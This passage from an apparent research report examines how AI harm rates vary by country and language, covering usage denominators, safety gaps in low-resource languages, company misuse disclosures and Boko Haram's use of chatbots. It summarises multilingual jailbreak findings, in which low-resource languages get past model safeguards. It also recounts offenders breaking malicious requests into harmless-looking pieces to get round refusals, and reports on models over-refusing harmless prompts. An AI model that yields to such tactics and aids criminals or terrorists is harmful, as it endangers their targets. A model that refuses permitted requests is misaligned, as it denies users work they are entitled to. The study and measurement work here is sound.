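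Many countries don't have their own estimate. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) gives countries with too little data the average for their region. In the early 2026 figures, 29 of the 46 African countries have a regional average, and about two thirds of Africa's working-age people live in those countries. Nigeria, Niger and ten other West African countries all have 10.1%. A researcher can't use these numbers to compare harm rates in Nigeria and Ghana.

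The averages can also produce odd results. The 2025 data gave Burundi the East African average of 6.4%. So few Burundians are online that this would mean 55% of the country's internet users used AI, a higher share than in Norway. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* names Malawi and Laos as countries where low-resource languages (those with little text for training models) are associated with lower AI use, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Laos has its own estimate, but Malawi's is an average shared with Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique, so it can't show much about how Malawi's languages relate to its AI use.

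Among countries with their own estimates, lack of internet access seems to explain much of the low use. Misra and colleagues found that in the 15 of these countries with the lowest internet access, only 9% of working-age people used AI, compared with 17% across all 111. Among people who were online, the figure was 23%, slightly above the 20% elsewhere. In Zambia, 12% of working-age people used AI, but 34% of those online did.

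### AI companies' own figures

Anthropic, which makes Claude, counts conversations rather than people. It samples a million conversations at a time, assigns them to countries by where the user appears to be, and divides each country's share of the conversations by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In the February 2026 sample, according to Anthropic, Australia had 1.6% of conversations and a score of 4.1. Singapore, Israel, Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States and Canada had higher scores.

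Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 gave scores for some poorer countries too. The table shows them next to Microsoft's estimates for the first half of 2025, which I divided by the world average of 15.1% so that 1 means average use in both columns.

| | AI users, all products | Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Canada | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| India | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Indonesia | 0.8 | 0.36 |
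| Nigeria | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Singapore has about seven times Nigeria's rate of AI use in the first column and 23 times in the second. The gap is probably wider in the second column partly because it counts conversations, so somebody who uses Claude all day counts many times. Claude's users are also unusual. Anthropic (2026) found that their most common tasks were mostly related to coding, and countries differ a lot in how many programmers they have. It also found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person tended to have a 0.7% higher score. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would have about five times the use.

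OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT put India in between. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* reports that India has 100 million of about 800 million weekly users, which is 12.5%, or about 0.7 on the table's scale. With the same incident records, India's harm rate per unit of use would be about three and a half times as high if the denominator were Claude conversations rather than Microsoft's estimate.

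OpenAI publishes less data that could serve as a denominator. *Ending the capability overhang* names Singapore and the Netherlands as countries where an especially large share of people use ChatGPT, and the United States and India as those with the most users. OpenAI also ranks countries by messages per person where its privacy thresholds allow, but a rank doesn't show how many messages people send. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that weekly users have grown fastest in Africa and Asia since July 2023. It shows growth relative to each region's own starting point, so a fast-growing region could still have few users.

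The company's usage data also exclude users under 18, and Search Engine Journal notes that they cover consumer plans and so miss much of the use in workplaces and classrooms. User counts also don't measure how much each person uses the models. Among more than 70 countries, people in the leading countries used three times as much of ChatGPT's reasoning capacity as people in the lagging countries.

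### Web traffic and surveys

The World Bank has ranked countries by visits to ChatGPT's website per internet user, using estimates from the analytics company Semrush. Misra and colleagues note that Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis ranked highest, probably because a few heavy users can dominate the traffic of a very small country. They also object that the measure ignores the third of the world's people who lack reliable internet access. This objection is fair if the aim is to describe whole populations, but researchers can correct for it by multiplying visits per internet user by the share of people online.

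Surveys can ask about any kind of AI use, including AI inside other apps, and they don't depend on one company's logs. But few countries have comparable surveys, and the Kenyan figure shows the risk of surveying only people who are online. People who answer online questionnaires also probably use AI more than other internet users do.

### Uses that leave no trace

Some kinds of use are missing from most of these sources, and they are probably more common in some countries than in others.

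When several people share a computer or an account, a count of users includes only one of them. Such sharing is probably more common in poorer countries. Counting conversations avoids the problem because it includes everyone's use.

A VPN can make people appear to be in another country by routing their traffic through a server there. The Seychelles has a Claude score many times higher than that of any similar country, and VPN traffic is a likelier explanation than unusually high use by residents. ChatGPT and Claude are unavailable in China and Russia, so people there who reach them through a VPN add to another country's total.

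Microsoft's list includes Chinese and Russian chatbots, but Misra and colleagues warn that its data are sparse in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Iran and Russia were still among the 15 fastest-growing countries in the early 2026 edition. Misra and colleagues found that China's share of users rose from 8% to 20% in the months after DeepSeek's launch in January 2025, but a year later the estimate was 16.4%. Some people may have lost interest, and others may have moved to Doubao, a very popular chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance. Doubao was not among the 19 services on the 2025 list.

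Usage measures also miss some assistants built into other software. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that Microsoft's measure leaves out AI features in products such as office software. Counts of visits to AI websites would omit people who only use Meta's assistant inside WhatsApp, which is the main way people communicate online in many African and Latin American countries.

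Finally, anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer or server, where no AI company sees the conversations. There may be few such users, but they matter for misuse because criminals who want to avoid a company's monitoring have a good reason to run models this way.

### Africa's records per person and per user

Africa has about 18% of the world's people but, as Iradukunda reported, only about 4.2% of the AIID's records and 1.3% of the AIM's. Lower use of AI could explain some of this gap.

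Microsoft estimates that 17.8% of working-age people worldwide used AI in early 2026. The average of its estimates for African countries, weighted by their approximate working-age populations, is about 11%. Africa has about 16% of the world's working-age people, less than its share of the total population because so many Africans are children. It therefore has about 16% × 11 / 17.8, or 10%, of the world's AI users.

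| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Africa's share of records | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Shortfall against its share of population (18%) | 4.3 times | 14 times |
| Shortfall against its share of AI users (10%) | 2.4 times | 8 times |

About 68 of the AIID's 1,618 records are African. There would be 291 if records were proportional to population, and 162 if they were proportional to AI use. Lower use therefore accounts for 129 of the 223 records missing relative to population, or 58%. For the AIM, it accounts for just under half. The rest could be missing because AI harms African users less often or because the databases record fewer of the harms, and this calculation can't distinguish between the two. Lower use also can't explain why the AIM's shortfall is three times the AIID's, because the same denominator applies to both.

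The estimate that Africa has 10% of users is shaky. If Microsoft missed half of Africa's users, for example because they use AI through WhatsApp, and missed nobody elsewhere, Africa's share would be 18%. The AIID's shortfall per user would then be as large as its shortfall per person. But if the whole continent used Claude as little as Nigeria did in 2025, Africa would have only 3 or 4% of Claude conversations, and the AIID would have no shortfall relative to that share. The AIID's records also go back to February 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and include AI systems that aren't chatbots.

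South Africa's rate of AI use, 23.1%, is the highest in Africa and above the world average, so it is hard to argue that South Africans are safe because few of them have access to AI. The country has about 1% of the world's AI users and would have about 17 entries in the AIID if entries were proportional to use. Mawson found 12, but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

### When the people at risk aren't users

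Estimating exposure to harm from usage data assumes that the people who use AI are the people it might harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice or a lawyer who relies on an invented court case, but not for fraud and disinformation, which can harm anyone scammers and propagandists can reach, whether or not they use AI.

This affects the calculation for Africa because most of the African records concern deepfakes, scams and other harms of this kind. A better denominator for these harms would be closer to the number of people with a phone or a social media account. Africa's share of those people is probably between its 10% share of AI users and its 18% share of the population, so the AIID probably under-records these harms by a factor of between 2.4 and 4.3. Correcting for AI use therefore understates the under-recording.

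Even the number of people with phones is only a rough guide, since scammers may prefer to call richer countries. A better measure would be the number of people who received a scam call or saw a fake video. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating exposure to cloned-voice fraud by combining census data on age with surveys of how often people encounter scams.

The number of AI users in a country may still help estimate how many people there could commit fraud with AI. But the fake-news scam that targeted teenagers in North Carolina ran from South Africa, so dividing the number of victims by the number of AI users in South Africa would combine victims in one country with users in another. Such a rate would make a country with many scammers and few victims look dangerous to live in, even though most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

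Sometimes no one has a usable estimate of how many people were targeted. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no figure if the plausible range spans more than a hundredfold. That is better than dividing by the number of AI users just because that number is available.

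## Whether models are less safe or less accurate in some languages

The AIID's 2.4-fold shortfall of African records per AI user does not show whether those users are harmed more or less often than others. One reason h might differ between countries is that chatbots work worse in some languages. If African users get worse answers than Americans do, they suffer more harm on average, and the AIID is missing more harm than the shortfall suggests.

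### How a model comes to treat languages differently

English dominates every stage of a language model's development. The model first learns to predict words from an enormous collection of text, most of it in English and a few other languages. Developers then train it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on safety training in many languages, reports that safety researchers underrepresent low-resource languages and usually just translate English examples when they do cover them. Finally, developers test the model. Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission complained at a summit in February 2026 that they mostly use English benchmarks, even though India has 22 official languages, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

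Some of what a model learns in English carries over to other languages, so a model that refuses to help with a poisoning in English may recognise the same request in Swahili. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested this by looking inside models as they read harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of model and language, the internal pattern that goes with refusing in English was less than a tenth as strong as in English. The researchers concluded that the models represented what the requests meant but did not connect it to their safety training. This measure is indirect, because a model could refuse in Hausa through some other internal pattern, so the answers need checking too.

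Many companies also use guard models, separate programs that check messages for harmful content. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that one recent guard model covers 17 languages and another covers 119, but that much of their training data is machine-translated English. By comparison, Africa alone has over 2,000 documented languages.

### Harmful answers and wrong refusals

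In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4's safeguards failed to stop 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, compared with under 1% in English. Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user had no bad intent. In XSafety, an early test in ten languages, all four models covered gave more unsafe answers outside English, according to *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026).

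*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that harmful answers had become rare in newer models and that the language of a request no longer significantly predicted them.

Government AI safety bodies, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK, jointly tested two openly downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and found a modest gap between English and other languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts, in ten languages including French and Telugu, covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and the rate for every language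 was within about 10–15% of the rate for English.

A gap of that size can still matter a lot for h. If a model gave acceptable answers 88% of the time in English and 76% in another language, it would give unacceptable answers twice as often in the other language (24% versus 12%).

The gaps didn't closely follow national wealth. The two models handled attempts to make them ignore their instructions as badly in Japanese and Korean as in Swahili, with about half the answers acceptable for at least one of the models. On privacy, answers were worse in English than in other languages, by as much as 14% for one model. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same category of prompt, so a Kenyan's safety may depend more on which model they use than on which language they write in. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than those most people use now.

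A model can also fail by refusing harmless requests. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages spoken by more than 1.2 billion people. Some models refused too many harmless prompts in low-resource scripts or were overcautious about politics, while others let unsafe answers through. Safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time.

That figure is less bad than it looks if it counts only prompts on which all 12 languages agreed. If the verdict in each language independently matched the usual one 84% of the time, all 12 would match on only about 12% of prompts. Such a score falls as a study includes more languages, so it's a poor way to compare studies.

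### News

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search on fresh news every day for two weeks in February 2026. The multiple-choice questions were based on articles from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services, and each was in the same language as its article. The chatbots answered 91.3% of the questions correctly in English, between 88.9% and 90% in four of the other languages, and 79.3% in Hindi, where all six did worst.

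The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often retrieved the wrong sources. When people asked in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the models gave the 10–12% figure found in English sources. Across all the languages, finding the wrong source or no useful source accounted for 71.5% of errors. Part of the Hindi gap came from the choice of stories, because BBC Hindi covers more local and education news, on which chatbots do worse in every language. Comparing stories on the same topic reduced the gap but did not remove it.

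Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so a large population doesn't guarantee good service. Better models also don't seem to be closing the gap. Excluding the weakest chatbot, the other five still made 19.6 errors a day in Hindi, two to three times as many as in each of the other languages (6.6 to 9.6).

The French result is more encouraging for Africa, because the questions came from BBC Afrique, which serves French-speaking Africans, and the chatbots did almost as well on them as on American news. But BBC stories are unusually easy to find online, and a Senegalese person asking in Wolof about a story in a local paper would probably get less accurate answers.

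How reliable a chatbot is in a language depends on more than the amount of text available in it. In a seven-language audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, chatbots failed 55% of the time in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in English and 34% in French, according to the Social Science Research Council. Russian and Chinese both have a huge amount of text online, but NewsGuard blamed the chatbots' reliance on lower-quality sources and state-controlled narratives in those languages.

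A study in *Nature* in May 2026 found a similar effect in training data. In the study, ChatGPT said in English that China was not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it said that the answer depended on how you define democracy (Tang 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English (Fortune 2026). A Chinese speaker in Malaysia or Canada would presumably get the same answers as one in China, so this difference doesn't follow national borders.

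### Voting and health

Before Ghana's election in December 2024, researchers asked four chatbots eleven questions about how to vote, in English and in four Ghanaian languages. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Bots on Ballots*, only 24% of the answers were fully correct. ChatGPT got 73% right in English, 18% in Akan and none in Ga. Claude did better in Akan and Dagbani, with 82% right, than in English, with 55%.

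The percentages come from eleven questions, each asked once, so 73% is eight correct answers and 18% is two. Claude answered nine correctly in Akan and six in English. ChatGPT's drop from eight to two is too large to attribute to chance, but smaller differences between languages could easily be chance. Gemini declined to answer 73% of the time, which the researchers considered better than giving wrong answers.

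The gap in Senegal was much smaller. AfricTivistes' *AI and Elections* (2025) describes a test of five chatbots on fourteen questions about the country's 2024 legislative elections. According to AfricTivistes' *AI Continues to Disinform Users on Electoral Questions*, 47% of the answers in Wolof and 41% in French were wrong or partly wrong, which is 33 and 29 answers out of 70. The study concludes that chatbots pose a particular risk to voters who use local languages, but a difference of four answers is weak support for that. The test is better evidence that the chatbots were unreliable for Senegalese voters in both languages.

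These models are old now, but current ones also do worse in some languages. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 2,400 prompts about voting in ten American states, and found that they did worse in Spanish than in English. Valeria de la Fuente, who worked on the report, suggested that fewer Spanish sources were available. In 2024, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* had also found that most models of the time did worse in Spanish.

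A model's quality in one language can vary by topic. There is plenty of Spanish text overall, but probably little about, say, postal voting rules in Arizona. A chatbot may therefore do well in Spanish on Mexican elections and badly on American ones, so a Spanish score from one country could be misleading in another. A national average also hides differences within a country. For example, a database would record American voters who ask in Spanish and those who ask in English both under the United States.

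A misunderstanding in health advice could be dangerous. At the February summit, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some local languages the expression for "waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water". A system that translated word for word could miss that a woman was in labour. Sibande was describing a risk and gave no rate for such errors, and the news audits don't measure it either. Most medical facts are the same everywhere, so what a model learned in English may be useful in Malawi. But people describe their symptoms in local ways, so a health audit would have to use descriptions from real patients.

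### Answers about African politics

In August 2026, African experts warned that chatbots' inconsistent answers on political topics could damage trust across the continent, ITWeb Africa reported in *Bias in AI chatbots triggers African concern*. One of them, Faith Mpara, pointed out that much less has been written online about Nigeria's #EndSARS protests or Ethiopia's Tigray conflict than about comparable Western events.

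The experts were commenting on the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which didn't test any African countries. The board, which reviews the decisions of Facebook's owner Meta, asked ten models to write protest flyers and mocking limericks about leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, compared with 34% of those about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where the authorities enforce laws against criticising them. The board couldn't determine why the refusal rates differed.

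The researchers sent every request in English from Australia and varied the country that the request was about. The study therefore doesn't show a language gap or a difference in treatment between users. A Ugandan who wanted a flyer against the president might get similar refusals, but the study doesn't show this either. Differences based on the country being discussed are another kind of geographic variation, and they would affect exiles and foreign journalists as much as residents.

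Hezron Ochiel's analysis on allAfrica (2026) examined 1,083 citations that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity gave when answering humanitarian questions about ten African countries. Only 5.5% came from organisations based in the country, while 68.8% came from the UN or other multilateral bodies. This resembles the Hindi problem, where chatbots passed over local sources, but citing the UN isn't an error. It would also help to know how often chatbots cite local organisations on a crisis in Europe.

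*Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) asked Llama-3 8B, a small older model, for eight AI statistics about each of 213 countries and territories. Ten of the 30 places where the model most often refused were in Sub-Saharan Africa. But Angola was both among those 30 and among the 20 places for which the model most often gave a figure, which suggests that eight questions per country are too few to rank them. Hung also didn't check whether the figures were correct, so the refusal rates don't show which countries the model serves worse, since admitting ignorance is better than inventing a number.

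### Detectors of fakes

AI tools meant to prevent harm, such as fake-news and deepfake detectors, may also work less well outside the West. *News about Global North considered Truthful!* (Mandava, P and Bhadra, 2025) trained a fake-news detector on Western articles and tested it on Indian ones. The detector labelled 482 of 937 fake items as real (51%) and 285 of 890 real items as fake (32%).

The researchers attribute the errors to detectors learning which words go with fakes. The word "Trump" appeared in 53% of the fake Western articles and 2% of the fake Indian ones, so the association a detector learned from Western news was of little use in India. A detector trained on Indian news did even worse on Western news, missing 847 of 937 fakes. Indian outlets' stories about the West tend to be true, so it had probably learned to treat Western names as a sign of truth. Detectors can therefore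 fail in richer countries too, but poorer countries are more likely to have to use one built elsewhere. The detector's design dates from 2020, and the results are weak evidence of how well today's language models check facts.

The evidence on deepfake detectors is thinner. The AI Incident Database entry *Bias in AI Deepfake Detection Undermines Election Security in Global South* relies on a single 2024 *WIRED* article. The entry says the tools prioritise English and Western faces and are reportedly less accurate on material from elsewhere, but it gives no error rates.

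Detector errors also affect p. If a detector misses a cloned voice in Hausa, a fact-checker may never attribute the clip to AI, and a harmful deepfake will go uncounted. If it wrongly flags a genuine recording, a database may record an AI incident that never happened.

### From test scores to harm rates

A test score can show that a model is worse in a language without showing how much more harm it does to people who speak it. The scores could be misleading for several reasons.

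Translated prompts may not reflect what speakers of a language would ask. In the safety institutes' test, one Telugu prompt asked about the parentage of someone in Yokohama because the original was Japanese, a question few Telugu speakers are likely to ask. The model's reply was incoherent and switched between Telugu and English. *How I Aligned Your Model* found that prompts adapted to local circumstances revealed safety failures that translated ones missed, so tests that only translate English prompts probably understate the safety gap between languages.

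Graders are another source of error. Most languages in the joint test had few reviewers. The Cantonese prompts were in the Hong Kong dialect, but the Canadian team graded the answers by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some of the supposedly harmful requests invalid. Many researchers save money by having a language model grade the answers. Vij and colleagues compared one such grader with people and found that it disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, which is as large as the gap between languages that the test was meant to measure. Most often, they disagreed because the automated grader accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. If models give such answers more often in some languages than in others, automated grading could hide a real difference.

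*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that a model can also appear safe on such tests because it writes the language badly. A model that can barely write Twi will produce nonsense, which harms few people but doesn't help them either. As models improve in Twi, harmful answers could become more common for a while, unless safety training improves at the same rate.

Test questions are also better formed than real ones. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested correctly answered 88–96% of well-formed questions, but only 19–70% of questions that contained a subtle false assumption. According to a UNESCO and University College London report on climate questions, which allAfrica (2026) describes, even the best models often abandoned correct answers when the user disagreed. A country where a false rumour is widespread could therefore have a higher harm rate than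 its neighbour, even if both use the same model in the same language.

Finally, many people don't use chatbots in their first language. Suppose that harmful answers are twice as common in Swahili as in English, and that Kenyans hold a fifth of their conversations in Swahili and the rest in English. Kenya's harm rate would then be only 20% higher than if all those conversations were in English. Democracy Reporting International noted that it had no data on which chatbots Ghanaians use, let alone in which language.

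Switching to English doesn't remove the problem. Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Poole-Dayan and others, which found that chatbots gave less accurate answers to people with weaker English or from outside the United States, and that the two disadvantages compounded. A test in standard English or Swahili would miss this.

Even a large language gap would be small compared with some possible differences in recording. The Hindi news result implies two to three times as many errors, whereas the invented example of six filters produced a seventeenfold difference in p. The language gap also means that a larger difference in recording is needed to explain Africa's missing records. If African users were harmed one and a half times as often as others, the AIID's 2.4-fold shortfall per user would imply that it was 3.6 times less likely to record a harm to an African user. This calculation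 applies only to harms that chatbots do to their own users, not to the deepfakes and scams that dominate the African records.

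## Criminal and terrorist misuse: company reports and field research

The tests in the previous section mainly concern people who ask a chatbot for help and get a wrong or unsafe answer. Criminals and terrorists use the models to harm others and try to hide it, so little of what they do reaches the newspapers that the AIID and the AIM draw on. Some evidence comes instead from AI companies, which investigate accounts on their own services and publish some of the results, and from a few researchers who interview people who took part in the misuse. In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI's reports pointed mostly to China, Russia and Cambodia, while one of the first in-depth field studies came from northeastern Nigeria.

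### How a company finds an account

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on people who misuse their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. The cases involve ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. Most concern text, and some concern images.

Investigators get their leads in several ways. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a tip from Meta led OpenAI to an account used to write pro-Russian articles about African politics. In another case, scammers texting American phone numbers in bulk happened to message an OpenAI investigator. In a third, security firms' reports helped identify a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Some users revealed what they did, such as those in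 Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

Requests to translate a message, fix code or set up a website look harmless individually, so OpenAI's investigators look for patterns of behaviour across many requests. This makes large operations much easier to find than people working alone. A scam centre that OpenAI said was in Myanmar used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places, draw up schedules and manage accounts. Three translation requests a week from one person would show almost no pattern. A country where large compounds run most of the fraud will therefore probably appear in the reports sooner than one with just as much fraud by individuals.

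### How an account gets a country

Many of these users hide their location with a VPN, so investigators have to infer it from other clues. In one of the February 2026 cases, the users posed as staff of a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of mainland China, rather than the Traditional ones typical of Hong Kong. They were also mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that the accounts likely originated in China. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators also relied on vocabulary used in China's public security system.

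The language of a prompt is a good clue to the user's location if it is Chinese or Korean, since most people who write in those languages live in a few places, but a poor one if it is English, French, Spanish or Arabic, which are used in many countries. Russian can also be misleading. One operation flooded Argentine websites with comments about the arrest of an alleged Russian cult leader. Most of its users wrote in Russian, but OpenAI placed different parts of it in Armenia, Uruguay, Argentina and Kazakhstan, as well as in Pakistan, where somebody working for hire wrote in English.

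OpenAI sometimes does not name a country. It described the users in one malware case only as Russian-speaking. It also declined to attribute a group of Korean-language accounts, although their active hours and subjects matched activity that security companies associate with North Korea. Offenders who write good English and keep irregular hours may be even harder to locate, and cases that aren't linked to a country can't be included in a geographic count.

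### The countries that appear most

Six of OpenAI's disclosures between October 2025 and October 2026 describe 20 cases in total. Three of the six have already been mentioned. Of the others, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is about a fake think tank, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* is about one Russian and one Iranian operation. The sixth concerns an action against scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet, which TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes. The table sorts the cases by where OpenAI thought the users were.

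| Date | Cases | China | Russia or Russian-speaking | Cambodia | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 Korean-language; 1 covering scam networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria |
| February 2026 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 across Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and others |
| June 2026 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| August 2026 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| October 2026 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 Iran |
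| Total | 20 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

China and Russia account for 13 of the 20 cases. ChatGPT is not officially available in either country, so their official user counts are zero and can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse per user.

OpenAI traced none of the 20 cases to the United States or India, its two largest markets. India has about an eighth of ChatGPT's users, so it would be expected to have two or three cases if they were spread in proportion to use. Even then, it would have none about 7% of the time by chance, so its absence doesn't prove much. It is less plausible that nobody in the United States used ChatGPT that year for a crime as serious as those in the reports.

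Sorting the cases by where the targets are gives a different list, and Cambodia, which is near the top of the table, would probably not appear on it. One Cambodian network targeted Indonesian men looking for romance, and another posed as law firms to cheat Americans who had already lost money to fraud. Nigerian scammers wanted to reach wealthy people in Latin America. The account that Meta flagged wrote for Facebook pages posing as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola.

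A count of cases also gives equal weight to cases that differ enormously in how much harm they do. The two Chinese operations in June 2026 tried to stir up Americans about data centres and tariffs, and hardly anyone engaged with their posts. The Cambodian romance scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, though OpenAI based this on the scammers' own messages, which it couldn't verify.

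### What a company can't see

In February 2026 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The person had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The person later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports, which OpenAI saw because of this request, also described a much larger effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models that the operators ran on their own equipment.

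A company also can't see what its users do on a competitor's service, and many offenders use more than one. The account that Meta flagged apparently made images with Google's Gemini, and a Chinese-language phishing group asked ChatGPT how to automate more of its work with DeepSeek. If OpenAI bans these users, they can move to a service whose owner publishes no reports on misuse.

Adding up different companies' reports would capture more misuse, but it could count the same offender twice. For example, Anthropic exposed an operation in 2025 that OpenAI linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

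Companies publish only part of what happens on their own services. OpenAI said in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to spot scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as others used it to carry them out. If "millions" means at least two million, people were using ChatGPT for scams at least about 670,000 times a month. OpenAI did not break these figures down by country. A breakdown would be a better guide to the geography of fraud than a list of networks, even if VPNs put some users in the wrong place.

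Companies also choose which threats to pursue. OpenAI describes its reports as part of an effort to stop authoritarian governments from using AI to control their citizens or coerce other states, and to fight crime and scams. A company with these priorities will presumably hire people who read Chinese and Russian and know how state propaganda works. It may have fewer people who would recognise an armed group in West Africa, and none of the 20 cases involves a jihadist group.

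### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement that emerged in northeastern Nigeria in the early 2000s. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million in the Lake Chad region, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. On 10 July 2026, Antonia Juelich, who studies technology and terrorism at the University of Cambridge, published *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a study of how the movement uses chatbots.

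Mohammed (2026) reports in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* that the study draws mainly on 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich interviewed them face to face and that they came from both of the movement's rival factions. According to the security publication ADF Magazine, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists whose involvement ended in 2024.

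Earlier research on terrorists' use of AI mostly concerned propaganda and recruitment. Juelich's interviewees described using chatbots for much more, including weapons, planning and logistics. They said that Islamic State operatives began training the faction affiliated with the group to use AI in around 2023, in person and online, and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. According to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), the chatbots used were ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which are American, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese. Factions set up teams of five to 20 people to question the models.

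Juelich told the news agency AFP that terrorist groups' adoption of AI had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought", according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Analysts at the think tank CSIS are more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, they expect the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and caution that many claims reflect worst-case speculation more than demonstrated use. That caution applies less to the Boko Haram study, which describes actual use, but the use was conventional, roughly as CSIS would predict. Juelich and CSIS mostly disagree about how quickly groups adopt the technology.

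The companies' main response was that the study describes old models. They told the *New York Times* that their safeguards had improved significantly since 2024, when most of the use took place. That may well be true, but ASIS International cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. Some of the answers to the other 43% may have been useless to a terrorist, so 43% is an upper limit on how often the models helped.

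Better refusals would also not prevent all of this misuse. The former members sought some ordinary advice, on subjects such as vehicle repair and logistics, that no safeguard is designed to block. OpenAI's investigators found the same in their criminal cases, where the models refused openly malicious requests and the offenders asked for harmless-looking pieces of work instead.

National figures for AI use would not have revealed any of this. Microsoft's figure for Nigeria is only a regional average, and Boko Haram got part of its access from abroad. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the laptops came with VPN software. The companies' logs may therefore not have placed the users in Nigeria. The people at risk live within the group's reach around Lake Chad, in Nigeria, Niger, Chad and Cameroon.

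### What 27 people can tell us

Juelich had studied the movement for almost a decade, but she said that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust-building. The interviews averaged about two per person, which gives a researcher the chance to go back over inconsistencies. The interviewees also came from two rival factions, so they had less opportunity to agree on a story.

The interviewees' memory is a problem, but it's hard to say how serious because sources disagree on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts them in 2023 and 2024, with a few in 2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) puts them in 2025 and 2026. On the first account, some members were describing events from a few months earlier, but on the second they were looking back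 a year or more, and up to three years for some of the training.

The interviewees are also an unusual group, since all had left the movement and were willing to talk to a foreign university's researcher. Commanders and technical specialists were more likely than ordinary fighters to have seen the AI teams at work, so their accounts may make AI seem more central than it was to most members. But people who left in 2024 can't describe what has happened since, and use may have grown.

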